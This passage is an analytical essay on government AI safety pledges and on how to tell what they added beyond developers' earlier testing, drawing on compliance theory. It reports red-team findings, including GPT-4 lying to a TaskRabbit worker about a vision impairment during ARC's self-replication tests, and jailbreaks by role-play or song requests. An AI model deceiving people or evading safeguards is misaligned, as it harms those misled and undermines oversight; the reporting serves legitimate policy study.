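# Developers' existing testing practice as the baseline for government AI safety pledges

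## What the pledges say and how to tell what they added

An AI safety pledge is a public, non-binding commitment that a company makes at a government's request. These companies build *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at release. Governments have collected three main sets of pledges since 2023. In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments on testing, security and public reporting. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In the third set, some developers promised to let government staff test models before release.

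Much of what the pledges cover is work that a careful developer might do anyway, such as attacking its own model to find faults before customers do. A company can therefore keep its pledge fully without changing what it does. Whether that happened depends first on what the pledges require and which companies and models they apply to.

### The White House commitments

The July 2023 text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments. The companies promise to:

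1. Red-team their models, both in-house and with outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. Red-teaming means having people or programs attack or misuse a model on purpose to find its harmful behaviour.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat protection for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work and that a thief could copy.
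4. Give outsiders a reason to find and report vulnerabilities, for example through bounties.
5. Build mechanisms, such as watermarks, that let users know when audio or visual content comes from an AI system.
6. Report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
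8. Develop and deploy frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and early cancer detection.

The red-teaming commitment describes risks in the most detail. Companies are to examine whether a model could lower the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons, aid hacking, control physical systems, copy itself, or discriminate. A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as building weapons, hacking or copying itself. Under the reporting commitment, companies are to publish the safety evaluations they ran, although for dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure is responsible. They usually do so in a *system card*, also called a model card, a report published with a model that covers its capabilities, limits and safety tests.

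The text calls for a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming regime but does not specify how many testers a company needs, how long they should have, or which findings should stop a release. *External testing* is done by people outside the company, and *pre-deployment external testing* is done by them before release. The preamble and the White House's press material both promise tests before release, but the numbered commitment promises a regime "for all major public releases" and does not specify when the tests would take place.

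Companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which announced the second round, described the commitments as a bridge to government action while officials drafted an executive order. Apple became the sixteenth and last company to sign on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

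The scope clause limits the pledge more than any of its soft verbs do. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. That excludes every model on the market at the time of signing. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023) reads the pledge as applying only to the next generation of models. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that a new model only as powerful as GPT-4 would also be exempt.

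In September the White House reworded its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) so that the model-specific promises cover models more powerful than the most advanced one "produced by the company making the commitment". If a company's best model is well behind GPT-4 and it builds a better one that is still behind GPT-4, the September wording covers the new model and the July wording does not. The two wordings are nearly equivalent for the industry leader, and both omit the smaller, cheaper models that a developer sells beside its flagship. Neither version makes clear whether "current" means the day of signing or the day of each release. If it means the day of signing, the threshold stays at its 2023 level and almost every later flagship exceeds it, whereas if it means the day of release, a model is covered only if it is more powerful than the best one at that time.

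The new wording is also looser in places. Companies now promise to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a new sentence in the preamble states that different companies in the supply chain have different responsibilities. These changes made sense for a second round that included software firms and a chipmaker. The September announcement presents the commitments as those of the eight new companies, and neither it nor the revised text mentions any change for the first seven.

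Under its scope clause, the July pledge did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2, so tests that a company ran on those models cannot count as keeping it. They are evidence of what the company did without a pledge. The commitments on research and information sharing are not limited to particular models, so they took effect at once.

The signers intend the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force. A later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody undid the commitments. Nobody set up a way to monitor them either. On the day of the announcement, the journalists O'Brien and Miller noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight but gave no detail on who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

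### The Seoul commitments and the testing promises

The British government posted the second set, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May 2024. Of the sixteen companies that signed, nine had already signed the White House list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai brought the total to twenty on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

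The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with a paragraph that repeats the eight White House items almost word for word, from red-teaming to helping address the world's greatest challenges, and calls them "current best practices". Ten months after the first White House signing, governments and companies were thus describing the 2023 promises as things that good developers already did. The wording doesn't show whether the pledge had made them standard practice.

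What is new comes under three outcomes.

The longest outcome concerns risk management. Companies commit to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also commit to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and describe the safeguards that will keep a model below them. If no safeguard would be enough, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. Under the accountability outcome, companies commit to internal governance with assigned roles and enough resources. Under the transparency outcome, they commit to publish how they meet these commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also commit to explain what part, if any, outsiders play.

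By the Paris summit of February 2025, each company was to show how it had met the commitments by publishing a *safety framework*, a policy on which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. A few developers had published one before Seoul. A company that later changes its approach is to publish an update explaining why. The White House text has no equivalent requirement.

The Seoul text also differs in scope. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, whereas the July 2023 wording would have excluded models that only matched them.

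The Seoul text promises governments less than its length might suggest, and it qualifies each promise with "as appropriate." Companies should consider test results from outside evaluators and their home governments, take input from those governments on thresholds, and share with them details too sensitive to publish. A company's "home government" is that of the country where it is headquartered. This is the United States for most leading developers and China for Zhipu.ai, so the British hosts would not ordinarily qualify.

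The testing promises are simpler and give the government access to a model early enough for its own experts to look for dangers before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers agreed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to open their systems for pre-deployment testing. The government's experts work in a *government testing institute*, a state body that tests frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes have since made access agreements with individual companies.

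### Measuring an added effect

A company's *prior practice* is what it was demonstrably doing before it signed a pledge. The *baseline* is what it would have done after that if there had been no pledge. Prior practice is evidence for the baseline, but the two differ whenever a company's habits were changing anyway, as they usually were in a field this young. The *added effect* of a pledge is the company's practice after signing minus the baseline. A *compliance score* measures how closely the company's later conduct matches the text of the pledge, whatever caused that conduct.

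Suppose a company signs a pledge that breaks down into 30 items, 20 of which it already meets. Two years later it meets 25, so a researcher gives it a compliance score of 25 out of 30, or 83%. Its press office instead cites the five items added since signing. But the company was hiring red-teamers and planning a bug bounty well before the government approached it, and it would have met 23 items by then without the pledge. The pledge therefore added two items (25 − 23). The 83% score and the five-item gain are both accurate, but neither isolates the pledge's effect.

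Nobody observes the 23, so an outsider has to infer it from company plans, earlier trends or companies that did not sign, and each of these can mislead. Companies that did not sign compete with the signers for staff and customers, so a pledge may influence them too. The starting figure of 20 can also mislead. The White House met with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, two months before the first signing. If one of these companies had begun a new kind of test in June, the test would count as prior practice, although the government might well have prompted it.

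Wang and colleagues scored compliance with the eight White House commitments by dividing them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. They then searched public company documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that would justify a yes. The average across the 16 signers was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. A zero on an indicator means that the search found too little public documentation to justify a yes, so a company that does the work without documenting it publicly scores the same as one that does nothing.

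For every company and indicator, Wang and colleagues ran an automated query for what the company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first signatures and about nineteen months before Apple's. A practice that began in March 2023 could thus earn a point for keeping a promise made in July. This is appropriate for a compliance score, which measures only whether conduct matches the text. But the 53% does not show how much the pledge changed conduct, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it does. They ask for published reports that would clarify whether the companies acted differently than they would have without a commitment.

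There are four ways in which a pledge can add something, and they leave different traces.

A pledge can start a practice that the company would not otherwise have taken up. The Seoul pledge on thresholds may have done this for any developer that had no such policy and no plan for one. Evidence of this would be a practice that is absent from the company's earlier documents and appears soon after signing, preferably in a form that follows the pledge's wording.

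A pledge can extend a practice to companies that lacked it. If the leading developers already red-teamed their models, a pledge to do so may still be demanding for a company that did not. This effect would appear in the records of the seven Seoul signers from outside the White House list and of the September 2023 signers, whose scope clause covered models behind the frontier, rather than in the leaders' records.

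A pledge can stop a company from withdrawing a practice. Suppose the invented company met 20 items before signing and 20 two years later, but without the pledge would have let three lapse under commercial pressure. The pledge's added effect is three items, even though the company's record shows no change. Evidence of this effect has to come from what companies did when they had a reason to cut back.

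A pledge can also make a practice checkable. A company may run the same tests as before but now publish the results or let an outside body repeat them. This does not improve the testing, but outsiders learn whether it happens. The 2023 White House text does little to make practices checkable. Companies promise to publish reports on their new models that disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, but they do not promise a public account of how they keep the other commitments. As one remedy, Wang and colleagues recommend a transparency report from each signer six months after it makes a commitment. The Seoul pledge requires companies to publish a framework and explain later changes to it, which goes further than anything in the White House text.

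### High compliance and shallow promises

Scholars of international relations argued over the same problem in the 1990s, but about states rather than companies. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) held that states that enter an agreement change their behaviour over time to fit its terms. They defended this as a more useful working assumption than the cynic's claim that states break their word whenever it suits them. They thought nobody could verify the general level of compliance with treaties or test the cynic's claim.

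Chayes and Chayes give several reasons why states tend to comply with treaties. Governments cannot reopen every decision every week, so officials follow a treaty by routine once it is in place, and an official who proposes to break it has to persuade everyone else. Negotiation also changes what a state takes its interests to be. Several agencies argue over the draft, and the people who wrote it may end up running it and would find a breach personally embarrassing. States also feel obliged to comply. They take great care over wording, which would be strange if they felt free to ignore it. Once a state has signed, others expect it to comply, and a breach has worse consequences than the same act would have had before. On this account, most failures come from unclear wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. Chayes and Chayes even defended loose agreements, which critics dismiss as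 the lowest common denominator, because a loose agreement may be the start of more serious attention to the problem.

They did see a limit in the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas. The whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

Three years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered this school of thought in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was generally good but questioned whether it was evidence of cooperation. They describe a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsal is a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose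 their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break.

The missing quantity is difficulty, which Downs and colleagues call the *depth* of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Added effect starts from the same baseline but measures what the signer then does, not what the text demands. The invented company's pledge has a depth of 30 − 23 = 7 items, of which the company delivered two.

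Without a trustworthy estimate of the baseline, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the state of affairs at signing or a projection of the trend before it, and admit that both are crude substitutes. The invented company improved by five items when measured against the 20 at signing, but by two if its earlier trend would have brought it to 23.

They also explain why shallow agreements should be common. In their model, two states would each charge a 100% tariff if they did not cooperate. A treaty that lowers tariffs benefits both, but as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit, so deeper treaties need longer retaliation to hold. With their numbers, two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Where no state is willing to retaliate, states will sign agreements that require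 little of them and then keep them.

The cases that Downs and colleagues examine mostly fit this pattern. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, and the second left room for the arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%. Most cuts in emissions of ozone-depleting gases came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty credited with them. The later treaties that sharply reduced missiles and armies in Europe seem to have required a much larger departure from what states would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues are cautious about these treaties because the earlier trend describes the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. The same caution applies to AI companies, whose products, rivals and finances can change radically within the two or three years that a comparison needs.

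Neither theory fully applies to company pledges. They have no basis in treaty law, which weakens the argument from obligation, and they carry no penalty, which by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues should keep them shallow. The argument from routine may apply better than either, since a company's safety staff can cite a public promise in an internal dispute, and their opponents would then have to argue for breaking it.

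Both accounts predict that signers will score well on items they were already carrying out, so a high score on those items doesn't help in choosing between the theories. The accounts differ on items that were new and demanding. Downs and colleagues would expect companies to continue on their earlier trend after signing and leave the demanding promises unmet. Chayes and Chayes would expect companies to move gradually toward doing what the pledge says, even on unfamiliar items, with the remaining gaps concentrated where the wording is vague or the company lacks the means.

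The scores from Wang and colleagues partly support both sides. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, which is expensive, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But companies have good reason to publish little about security, and some of the eleven hardly develop models at all. Earlier signers tended to score higher, perhaps because the pledge had longer to affect them, but it is at least as likely that the companies with the least to change signed first.

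Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own thresholds after signing, which is rare in treaties. A promise never to deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk requires a large change if the company's next product is close to that level, and none if the level is far out of reach. Downs and colleagues would look for thresholds that no planned model will soon meet. Chayes and Chayes would look for thresholds that become more specific from one version to the next, once outsiders start to hold the company to them.

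The theories differ most about what a company will do when keeping a promise starts to hurt it, for example when a rival is about to release a stronger model and further testing would mean delay. Downs and colleagues would expect a company that expects no penalty to drop or weaken the practice. On the other view, the company would more often keep the practice, or argue about what the pledge requires and feel obliged to explain itself in public.

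## Company documents from before the July 2023 White House pledge

Dated documents are the best evidence of what companies were doing when the first seven signed the White House pledge on 21 July 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published descriptions of their safety testing by then, and Meta published its own the same month. The comparison below leaves out documents from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Inflection. Its only evidence on those four comes from CNN reporter Diamond (2023), who wrote in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* on the day of the signing that most of the seven already ran red-teaming exercises in-house, but did not say which ones. The comparison therefore does not assess these four, and their omission is not evidence that they did no testing.

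### OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and attached a system card to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The model had finished training in August 2022. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month and eventually used more than fifty. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that many had advanced degrees or industry experience, that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the selection probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

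The weapons tests covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Testers put questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. They could not get it to design a new biochemical substance, and its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. Cybersecurity specialists hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of source code but was poor at building working attacks. It was more useful for writing convincing fraudulent emails when the tester supplied background on the target.

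Another tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools, including a molecule search and a catalogue of purchasable compounds, and used the combination to find a substitute for a leukaemia drug. The drug was harmless, but OpenAI noted that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) that now operates independently as METR. ARC tested whether the model could keep itself running and spread without human help. It placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that ran the commands the model generated and let it delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and become harder to disrupt. It broke this question into smaller tasks, such as sending a phishing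 message to a particular person or installing a language model on a new server.

In one task, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 generated a note that it should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

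ARC's staff did some of the work themselves when they tested GPT-4. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview about the tests she led, Barnes explained that the team had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person carried out its browsing instructions. Sometimes the staff had the model generate several options and chose the most promising one. At other times they corrected a factual error to see whether the model would otherwise succeed. They wanted to estimate the most that GPT-4 could do, but they could not *fine-tune* it (train it further on examples of a task).

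ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, and OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet capable of it. However, ARC never had the final version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

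A few weeks later, OpenAI opened a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. SC Media, in *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program*, dated the announcement to 11 April 2023 and put the lowest reward at $200. In *Fortune*, Pringle (2023) presented the scheme as a possible windfall for ChatGPT users. TechTarget reported that the rules excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a directly verifiable security impact. Researchers could earn a reward for finding leaked access keys, but normally not for getting ChatGPT to give dangerous advice. OpenAI argued that model safety problems do not suit a bounty because they are not discrete bugs.

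### Anthropic

Anthropic published its red-teaming methods in 2022, before it had a commercial product. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers and collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. In each attack, a worker held a short conversation with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harmfulness, then used the scores to build safer assistants.

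Assistants trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better-scoring output, became harder to break as they got larger. The other three types of model showed no such trend. About fifty workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their crowdworkers' testing. Workers asked for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, but the researchers did not know whether any of them could tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The data contain no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations to cover such subjects. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff also found that a model would produce offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character, a weakness missing from the dataset.

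These were research models, so the paper shows that Anthropic knew how to red-team on a large scale, but not that it tested every product before release. ARC's tests of GPT-4 and of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, are more closely related to products. In ARC's summary of the tests, which METR dates to 17 March 2023, Barnes described ARC as a third-party evaluator for OpenAI and Anthropic, testing whether the models could gain resources and evade human oversight. The models could complete some of the necessary steps but not the whole activity. Barnes called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons".

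Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), ten days before the signing. Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement described an internal red-teaming evaluation that automatically scores the company's models on a large set of harmful prompts, with regular checks by staff. Unlike the 2022 crowdwork, this is a routine that a company can repeat for each new model.

Anthropic had also run a more specialised programme that it did not describe publicly until after the pledge. *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, which it published on 26 July 2023, reports more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over the previous six months. The experts used a private interface, without the monitoring that applied to ordinary users, to test whether Anthropic's model would give harmful biological information. The work must have begun around January 2023, months before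 the White House started its talks with the companies.

### Meta

Meta published *Llama 2*, its paper on the language models of that name, in July 2023. The red-teaming it describes took several months, so at least some of it predates the White House pledge. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contract workers and staff from outside vendors. Some were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights or ethics. Participants worked in small teams, each focused on one kind of risk or attack, and rated the resulting conversations.

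Meta measured how many prompts a tester could find in an hour that made the model break its rules. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the figure for a small version of Llama 2 fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, each new version also resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. These results come from one group of testers working for a given amount of time on English-language output, and a determined attacker with a new method might do much better.

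Meta also tested whether Llama 2 could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It reported only that the findings were "marginal" and that it had mitigated them. Its account leaves out the questions, the testers' qualifications and the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the tests were.

Testers found that they could reliably get around the safeguards of early versions by asking for a song or a story. Anthropic had reported a related weakness, role-play, the year before. Companies were evidently finding similar faults in separate exercises, so their pledge to share information about attempts to get around safeguards had some practical value.

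### Red-teaming and the dangers that the pledge lists

A company could have a large red team and still not test for most of the dangers listed in the White House pledge. The table below shows how far testing at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta covered five of them.

| Danger | OpenAI, on GPT-4 | Anthropic | Meta, on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Outside experts compared GPT-4 with search engines | Crowdworkers without known expertise in 2022; biosecurity experts in 2023, unpublished at signing | Specific tests, results given in one phrase |
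| Hacking | Outside specialists tested for vulnerabilities and fraud | No attacks involving code in the 2022 data | Specific tests, results given in one phrase |
| Use of tools | Testers linked the model to chemistry tools | ARC let Claude write and run code | No test described, though Llama 2 could call outside tools |
| Self-replication | ARC tested early versions | ARC tested Claude | No test described |
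| Bias and discrimination | Testing by experts and staff | A common subject of the crowdworkers' attacks | Measurements across demographic groups |

OpenAI tested one model for all five dangers. Meta had the most testers of the three, but its account of red-teaming describes no test of what Llama 2 could do with tools or whether it could copy itself. If the pledge affected testing at Meta, the effect is more likely to appear in these two areas than in the size of its red team. Meta might have had little reason to worry about self-replication in Llama 2, which it considered less capable than GPT-4, and the pledge's scope clause would have exempted such a model.

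Even OpenAI's coverage fell short of what ARC wanted. Barnes argued in June 2023 that a developer should have to pass a safety evaluation before training a much larger model, because internal use could be almost as risky as public release. She also said that ARC was still drafting its standards. The White House text includes no commitment to test before training.

Ee and O'Brien, researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, noted another gap in the pledge in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023). It does not specify whether outsiders will test the version about to be released or an earlier one that may still change. ARC had tested such an earlier version of GPT-4 four months before the pledge. The pledge also does not explain how a red team's results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore keep the promise while repeating what OpenAI did with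 GPT-4, including its main weakness.

### The eight commitments compared with earlier practice

In the next table, "common practice" means that documents show the activity at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before the signing. "Practice at some companies" means that they show it at one or two of the three, and "not found" means that they show it at none. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Inflection are not assessed, apart from Diamond's remark about internal red-teaming.

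| Commitment | Rating | Evidence and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming, in-house and by outsiders | Common practice in-house; practice at some companies for independent testers | All three had staff or internal tests. ARC tested GPT-4 and Claude. The outsiders in *Llama 2* were contractors and vendors |
| 2. Sharing information on risks | Practice at some companies | Ganguli and colleagues released their attack data and consulted three other companies; no standing arrangement |
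| 3. Protecting unreleased model weights | Not found | Companies seldom publish details of their security |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities | Practice at some companies | OpenAI's bounty, which TechTarget reported as excluding most model behaviour |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | Not found | The documents concern language models, which mainly produce text |
| 6. Reporting publicly on capabilities and limits | Common practice | OpenAI and Meta in detail, Anthropic more briefly in its product announcement |
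| 7. Research on societal risks | Common practice | All three studied bias or other social harms |
| 8. Building systems for major social problems | Not found | Safety documents are an unlikely place to record such work |

The three activities that count as common practice are also ones a company needs to sell a chatbot without harming its reputation. Testing a model for offensive answers and telling customers about its faults protect the developer as well as the public. The pledge would have added little at these three companies unless commercial pressure was about to make them cut back on these activities.

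The three "not found" ratings differ in how much they show. The rating for the eighth commitment shows almost nothing, because nearly any project in medicine or climate science would satisfy that commitment. The rating for model weights reflects secrecy at least as much as inaction. Ee and O'Brien reported that the government had already given leading AI companies cybersecurity briefings about the threat of theft, according to White House adviser Anne Neuberger. Some of the companies may have tightened their security before signing, partly because of this government attention, without leaving a public trace. Meta's position was different because it released the weights of many of its models on purpose, and the pledge doesn't limit intentional release.

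The earlier record shows the clearest unmet need for the commitment on information sharing. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had worked "in isolation" and that most organisations had strong reasons to keep their red-teaming findings to themselves. Results could embarrass the company or expose flaws in its product, and published attacks could help someone train a harmful model. The researchers consulted academics and representatives of three companies deploying language models, then released their own data. They asked for a neutral forum to settle who should red-team, what counts as a successful attack and how to publish the results. A company that releases its findings takes the risk alone while its competitors share the benefit, so a joint promise could plausibly lead companies to share findings they would otherwise withhold.

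### Reactions in July 2023

White House officials acknowledged to CNN that some companies had already enacted some of the commitments, but argued that together the commitments would raise standards. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran AI policy, said that outside red-teaming would prepare the way for government oversight. On this view, the pledge was valuable partly because officials and companies would gain experience before Congress passed a law.

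Diamond stressed that the pledge was the first time all seven companies had committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release. This is compatible with the record at OpenAI, which had already done so on its own initiative. An undated early homepage of ARC Evals lists only Anthropic and OpenAI as partners, with others under discussion, so independent testing for dangerous capabilities was far from universal. The pledge might have extended such testing to companies that lacked it, but Diamond was describing a new promise, which is little evidence of how many companies changed what they did.

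In Tampa Free Press' *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech; Experts Are Unimpressed*, Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the pledge "toothless" and predicted that everything would "continue on essentially as normal". Tech Brew (2023) reported similar doubts from the linguist Emily Bender and the technology policy scholar Brandie Nonnecke, who both thought the Federal Trade Commission, which had just opened an investigation into OpenAI, was a more effective regulator. Bender also suspected that a belief in human-like AI motivated the pledge, and suggested that Nvidia and IBM, which signed seven weeks later, were absent partly because they did not share that belief.

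James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, doubted the commitments because of the record of social media companies, which he accused of claiming to be responsible while putting profits first. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the commitments a valuable first step that must lead to binding rules. In a *New York Times* column whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?*, Kevin Roose asked whether promises without the force of law would change how the companies operate.

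None of these critics had evidence of what the companies would have done without the pledge, and neither did the officials.

O'Brien and Miller reported that Microsoft, one of the signers, announced additional commitments through its president, Brad Smith, on the same day as the pledge, including support for a licensing regime for highly capable models. That suggests the White House could have asked at least one company for more. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft would have agreed to more testing, since supporting a future law is easier than changing how a company builds its next product.

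### The Frontier Model Forum and watermarking

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after signing the White House pledge. Ee and O'Brien describe it as an industry body for the safe and responsible development of frontier models, whose aims include identifying best practices and enabling independent, standardised evaluations. The pledge asked companies to establish or join roughly this kind of forum. The timing and the match in content are what one would expect if the pledge had started something new.

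Five days is too short a time to create a joint organisation, though, so the four companies must have been discussing the Forum before they signed the pledge. The pledge may still have had an effect. Its text took shape over about two months of talks, and the White House had met the chief executives of the same four companies in May, so they may have planned the Forum because they knew the government wanted one. But Anthropic's researchers had been asking for shared norms since 2022, so the companies may already have been moving toward the Forum, in which case the pledge only endorsed their plan.

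Amazon, Meta and Inflection signed the same commitment but did not join the forum's launch. If the pledge alone had been enough to produce a forum, more signers would probably have taken part, although Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the three could share information in less formal ways.

Government involvement could also have helped the companies with a legal problem. Researchers had worried that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might limit cooperation on safety. Ee and O'Brien thought that White House support might ease that concern, which the companies could not do on their own. The pledge probably made the Forum easier to launch and may have brought it forward, but nobody has shown that the Forum would not have existed without it. The launch also does not show how much the Forum changed testing.

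The case that the watermarking commitment added something new is harder to assess. Diamond thought the commitment could lead to widespread watermarking. Ee and O'Brien noticed that its detailed text leaves out written material, although the White House announcement refers broadly to helping people know when content is AI-generated. The commitment would therefore not cover a disinformation campaign that uses written posts. Text is harder to watermark, but they could not tell whether that was the reason for the omission.

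The documents on GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2 cannot show whether watermarking was new, because these models mainly produce text. That would require earlier records of image and audio generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and of any marking tools Google or Microsoft were already building. If no marking existed in early 2023 and several companies introduced it soon after signing, it would be reasonable to give the pledge some of the credit. Without that comparison, one can conclude only that the pledge included a practice the companies' language-model documents did not describe.

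### Unpublished work and early starts

When Anthropic signed the pledge, experts had been testing its models for biological risks for about six months, but its public papers did not mention this work. They described crowdworkers who could not judge an answer about weapons, and suggested that experts might help. A reader relying on those papers would have concluded that Anthropic did not yet do expert testing for biological risk, and would have credited the pledge with starting it when the work became public five days later. Missing documents make prior practice look smaller than it was, and the pledge's added effect look larger.

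Companies also describe their earlier practice in documents written after the pledge. In *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, for example, Anthropic stated that it had given selected outside researchers access to Claude since 2022. This is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a paper dated before the pledge, and a company has an interest in showing that it was early.

OpenAI's published work on GPT-4 shows that the company spent months testing one model with outside experts, but not that it would have given the next model the same time or let the Alignment Research Center (ARC) test again. A single careful release is weak evidence for a baseline covering several years, especially when competitors are catching up.

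Anticipation causes the opposite error. If a company began a test early because it expected a pledge, the test counts as prior practice and the pledge's effect looks too small. The companies had plenty of warning and could see what the government cared about. Diamond described a months-long exchange with the White House after the May meeting. *Summer of AI Action*, a timeline from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, records that on 23 May the White House also published a new AI research plan and requested public comments on AI risks.

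The companies also influenced the text of the pledge. Anthropic wrote in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it had supported including red-teaming in the commitments. A developer that already red-teamed had good reasons to support this, because it could easily keep the promise and its competitors would have to do work it was already doing. Some of the overlap between the pledge and earlier practice therefore comes from the negotiations.

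Documents from before May 2023 are less likely to have been influenced by the White House talks. They include Anthropic's 2022 paper, OpenAI's system card, ARC's summary of its tests and the April bug bounty, and they are enough to show that expert red-teaming, outside tests for self-replication and detailed public reporting did not originate in the talks. Claude 2 and Llama 2 came out in July, while the talks were under way or ending. Meta says its rounds of red-teaming took several months but does not date them, so some of the work on Llama 2 may have begun before the May meeting and some after it.

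## Expert surveys and companies' answers to governments and journalists

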